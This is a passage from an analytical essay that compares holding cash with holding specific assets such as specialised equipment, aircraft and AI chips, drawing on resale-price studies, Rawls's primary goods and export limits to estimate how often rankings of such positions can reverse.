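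In most markets, buying and selling prices differ. If the machine costs $110,000 to buy and its owner can sell it for $90,000, then h is 0.91 (assuming part of a machine does part of the job) and r is 0.90. The break-even weight is about 0.52, so the ranking can easily reverse, but neither position leads by more than 0.1 on any goal. A good market makes reversals less important but not necessarily harder to produce. They disappear only when h or r reaches 1.

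### What used equipment fetches

*Displaced Capital* (Ramey and Shapiro, 2001) measures how much firms recover when they sell used equipment. It uses records from three aerospace plants in southern California that stopped operating in the 1990s, after the end of the Cold War cut military spending. The plants sold over 20,000 lots for $18.7 million, and one of them supplied the original prices of its more valuable equipment. After allowing for inflation and ordinary ageing, this equipment sold for an average of 28 cents per dollar of replacement cost.

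The discount was larger for more specialised equipment. The estimates imply that a machine bought for $100,000 and resold immediately would bring about $59,000 if it were a forklift, $38,000 if it were a standard machine tool, and $17,000 if it were a gantry profiler. Gantry profilers are at least 75 feet long and move large parts of a fuselage or wing to be cut, and few firms outside aerospace have any use for them. *Displaced Capital* also mentions a newspaper report of one that cost $5 million new and sold for $2,500.

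A buyer from another industry often pays only for the features it can use. One firm outside aerospace bought a wind tunnel that could produce winds of 270 miles per hour and rented it to bicycle-helmet designers and architects, most of whom needed only low speeds. Other aerospace companies paid about 40% more for equipment than outsiders did.

Patience made a difference too. One plant's owner had plenty of cash and spent four months looking for buyers privately before holding an auction, and aerospace firms accounted for 32% of its sales by value. Another plant's owner was heavily in debt and sold everything at auctions, and aerospace firms accounted for 4.6%. The equipment seemed similar, so Ramey and Shapiro attribute the difference to the second owner's impatience. So an owner who needs money this week has a lower r than one who can wait, even if they own the same machine.

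The aerospace industry was shrinking when these plants closed, which held prices down. Ramey and Shapiro contrast it with the airline industry, which was growing between 1978 and 1991. At their request, Todd Pulvino ran a similar calculation on 391 sales of used aircraft and found a discount of about 3%, too small to distinguish from zero. Aircraft are easy to fly to a new owner, and many airlines want the same models. Ramey and Shapiro add that an aircraft sold for a purpose other than flying, such as use as a diner, would surely sell for far less.

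Kermani and Ma's *Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms* extended the measurement to nearly 50 industries. American companies that reorganise in bankruptcy must estimate what their assets would sell for if they closed and sold everything over six months to a year. In about 400 filings from 2000 to 2018, the estimates for fixed assets such as buildings and equipment averaged 35% of book value after depreciation. The average was 62% for transportation services and 23% for personal services.

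Recovery rates can vary widely between assets within one industry. Car dealers would recover 88% of the book value of their stock but only 4% of that of their fixed assets, because anyone can resell a car, whereas showroom fittings are suited to a particular showroom. Three physical features explain nearly 40% of the variation between industries in recovery rates for fixed assets: how hard the assets are to move, how much design went into customising them, and how fast they wear out. Kermani and Ma estimate that assets with no transport costs, customisation or depreciation would have a recovery rate of about 100%.

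Most of these figures are appraisers' estimates, not prices from completed sales, and a bankrupt firm may have reason to understate what it would get by closing. Kermani and Ma checked them against actual auctions, including the aerospace sales, and found similar recovery rates. Their figures for intangible assets, such as patents, licences and brands, are less reliable. Payne-Mann and Sloan (2026), in *Intangible Asset Specificity*, argue that these are too high because they include money from assets that never appeared on the balance sheet. Kermani and Ma's estimate that intangible assets in the food industry recover 140% of their book value may be a sign of this problem.

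The table shows w calculated from some of these recovery rates using the formula. In the third column, an agent with cash can easily get most of what the asset provides, while in the last column it can get very little.

| Asset | Share of cost recovered (r) | Break-even weight if cash scores 0.8 on the asset's task | If cash scores 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gantry profiler | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Fixed assets, average industry | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
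| Forklift | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Used airliner | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

In the first three rows, how easily cash can buy the asset matters about twice as much as how well the asset resells. Only the airliner, which its owner can sell at almost no loss, has a break-even weight below 1/2 in both columns.

Firms sometimes pay to avoid this problem. Managers at a car factory told Ramey and Shapiro that they had paid 10% to 15% extra for machine tools that could easily be set up for different work. Suppose an ordinary tool costs $100,000 and, if the work changed, its owner would have to sell it for $38,000 and buy another. A flexible tool would avoid that $62,000 loss, so it is worth the extra $10,000 to $15,000 if the chance of a change is above roughly 16% to 24%. This ignores the time the factory would lose while replacing the ordinary tool.

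Kermani and Ma also find that uncertainty discourages investment more in industries where assets recover less of their value, as the option value of waiting would predict. They estimate that the effect would disappear if assets recovered 100%.

### Does wealth suit every way of life?

The formula assumes that an agent with cash can do well on goals other than the machine's task. Philosophers raised a version of this issue in response to John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't yet know what they would want from life. He assumed they would prefer more of what he called primary goods, such as income and wealth, because these are useful for almost any plan of life. Rawls's approach and POWER both involve judging a position before knowing the goal.

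Adina Schwartz objected that this assumption favours a society built on a preference for more wealth, which would be unacceptable to someone who later discovered she was a socialist. Thomas Nagel argued that the idea of primary goods favours individualistic conceptions of a good life over those that depend on how people relate to one another.

Rawls noted that nobody has to accept a larger share of wealth than they want. This is called free disposal, and it works for one person's share. Schwartz's socialist can give away her own money, but she can't give away her neighbours' money or remove their interest in getting more. If she values a society in which people don't compete for wealth, being free to refuse a share doesn't help her.

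Suppose a wealthy, competitive society scores 0.9 on private goals and 0.3 on communal ones, while a poorer society with stronger common institutions scores 0.6 and 0.8. The poorer society leads by 0.5 on communal goals and trails by 0.3 on private ones, so it ranks higher if communal goals have more than 3/8 of the weight. But giving one person in the poorer society more money, with everything else unchanged, can't make that person's position weaker. The possibility of reversals is therefore a strong objection to ranking whole societies by wealth, but a weak objection to ranking different amounts of money held by the same person.

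### Money and chips

Software can put the same chip to many uses, but computation alone can't achieve most goals, such as planting a tree or persuading a landlord. For those goals, the chip's owner has to rent it out or sell it for money first. An agent with money has to buy or rent computing power if its goal requires a large calculation. How the two positions compare therefore depends on how easily each agent can exchange one resource for the other.

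Chips do well on two of the three features that Kermani and Ma identify, since a graphics card is light enough to post and many buyers use the same standard models. They do worse on the third because they lose value quickly. Ramey and Shapiro cite earlier estimates by Charles Hulten and Frank Wykoff that industrial machinery loses about 12% of its value a year, and cars and computers up to 30%. At those rates, machinery keeps about 77% of its value after two years and a computer as little as 49%. These estimates are decades old and don't cover AI chips, but they show how much the rate affects the value an asset keeps.

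Suppose some goals need computing power now and the rest need money in two years. An agent with chips that lose 30% of their value each year scores 1 on the first kind and 0.49 on the second. An agent with money scores 0.5 on the first, because it has to wait in a queue, and 1 on the second. The positions tie when the goals that need computing now have about half the weight. If the chips lose only 10% a year, perhaps because a shortage keeps prices up, they score 0.81 on later goals and the break-even weight falls to about 0.28. Counting what the owner could earn by renting out the chips in the meantime would lower it further.

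Entire data centres probably lose more of their value on resale than the chips inside them do. Airlines' fixed assets recover only 51% of their book value on average, even though used aircraft sell for about their replacement cost after allowing for age. Kermani and Ma explain this gap by noting that airlines also own spare parts, training equipment and maintenance buildings. Similarly, a buyer may want a data centre's processors but not its cooling system or building.

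**Prices above the list price.** Shortages don't always make reversals possible. The RTX 5090, the graphics card from the comparison with the mining machine, has often sold above its launch price of $1,999. Suppose the going price is $3,000 and a seller keeps $2,700 after fees. Someone who bought a card at the launch price can use it or sell it, and so has more options than someone with $1,999 in cash, who can't buy one. The card ranks higher under every weighting. Someone with $3,000 in cash can buy the card or spend the money on something else, and never ranks below the card's owner. The list price and market price differ during a shortage, so which comparison is fair depends on which price is used to match the two positions.

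Reversals return when a buyer cannot get chips soon at any price. If a manufacturer keeps its listed price but decides which customers to serve first, an agent at the back of the queue may score close to 0 on an urgent calculation, however much cash it has. An agent with chips may be unable to sell them freely because of the terms on which it bought them. When both obstacles are present, the comparison falls in the bottom right cell of the market table.

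A firm can also hold computing power through a long-term contract that reserves it for years ahead. This breaks free disposal, because the firm can leave the machines idle but still has to pay for them. Suppose one firm has committed $100 to 100 hours of computing time, and another has kept its $100. If the price later falls to $0.60 an hour, the first firm has overpaid by $40, and if the price rises to $1.50, it has saved $50. If the firm can resell its hours at the market price, the contract is worth more on average than the cash when the chance of a rise is above 4/9.

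If the firm with the contract can't resell its computing time, it scores 1 on goals that need that time and 0 on the rest. Suppose the firm with cash could buy 70% of the hours it needed at short notice. The contract then gives more power only if goals that need computing have more than about 0.77 of the weight. If no hours were for sale at short notice, the threshold would fall to 1/2.

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, changing the rules several times. A company in China can therefore no longer freely exchange money for the restricted chips, while a company in California with the same money may only have to wait for them. Even if both companies weight goals identically, the ranking of cash against chips can differ between them because they have different options.

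Buyers can sometimes get around such limits. Auctioneers told Ramey and Shapiro that manufacturers in China and India bought a significant part of the aerospace equipment they sold, and a newspaper reported that China had illegally obtained some weapons-making equipment through people who attended defence-industry auctions. A company that could get restricted chips through intermediaries, late and at a premium, would have an h between 0 and 1. It would also risk being caught, which has the same kind of effect as the thieves on the train.

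**Electricity and memory.** Chips need other resources, such as electricity and memory, to be useful. If a firm has 100 chips and enough electricity for 60, another 40 chips add nothing to what it can compute today. The firm would be better off with the money those chips cost, unless it can resell them or expects to get more electricity soon. If a new power connection takes two years and chips lose 30% of their value each year, chips bought now will lose about half their value before the firm can use them. Similarly, more electricity adds nothing to what a firm can compute if it already has spare electricity and no chips.

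Memory can be a bottleneck in the same way. A chip that can't hold a model in its memory will run it slowly or not at all, even if it can do enough calculations per second. This makes "more computing power" ambiguous. If one system does more calculations per second and another has more memory, each can do things the other can't, so which is more powerful depends on the weights of the goals that need speed and those that need memory.

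### A rough estimate

No study seems to have measured how often reversals occur for real resources. That would require both a weighting of goals and a list of the comparisons that agents actually face, and the theoretical work supplies at most the weighting. Gallow says he knows a natural way to spread probabilities over an agent's desires but not over possible decisions. Tarsney leaves the size of the bias towards power to future research. He notes that the size could be calculated for any given choice if the scores were independent and evenly spread, but that the hard part is justifying such assumptions.

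Resale data show how much an owner loses by selling, but not how long a buyer must wait or what share of people's goals the asset serves.

A rough estimate is still possible. In the table below, a pair of positions counts as reversible if each leads by at least 0.1 on some goals, and if someone could reasonably give those goals a tenth of the weight or more. This rule excludes the firm with extra servers and the machine that cost $110,000 and brought its owner $90,000, because in both examples at least one position never leads by 0.1. The shares are judgements rather than measurements, and the order of the rows is more reliable than the numbers.

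| Comparison | Estimated share of pairs that are reversible | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| More money against less, already in hand | Under 5% | The owner can leave the surplus unused |
| Cash against standard goods in a busy market | 5–15% | Both exchanges are quick and cheap |
| Cash against chips the buyer can get at the listed price | 10–20% | Chips lose value, but cash can buy them when needed |
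| Cash against specialised equipment | 30–60% | Resale is poor, and delivery may be slow |
| Trying to get more money against not trying | 50–75% | The effort delays urgent goals and adds nothing to satisfied ones |
| Cash against chips under a queue, export limit or contract without resale | 60–80% | Neither position can easily turn into the other |

The first and fifth rows concern the same resource but differ in the effort of getting it. Evidence that people are better off with more money is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent would seek it.

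The estimate for specialised equipment has a wide range because it depends on delivery times, which neither set of resale data includes. If most machines could arrive within days, cash would dominate in most of these comparisons, and the share would drop towards that of standard goods. If most took a year, the share would be closer to that in the last row.

The numbers also depend on how large a lead the rule requires. If a lead of 0.05 were enough, the second and third rows would rise the most, because pairs with a 20% gap between buying and selling prices would then count as reversible. If each position had to lead by 0.3, the last row would change least, because an agent that can't get chips in time scores close to 0 on an urgent calculation, and an agent with a contract it can't resell scores close to 0 on everything else.
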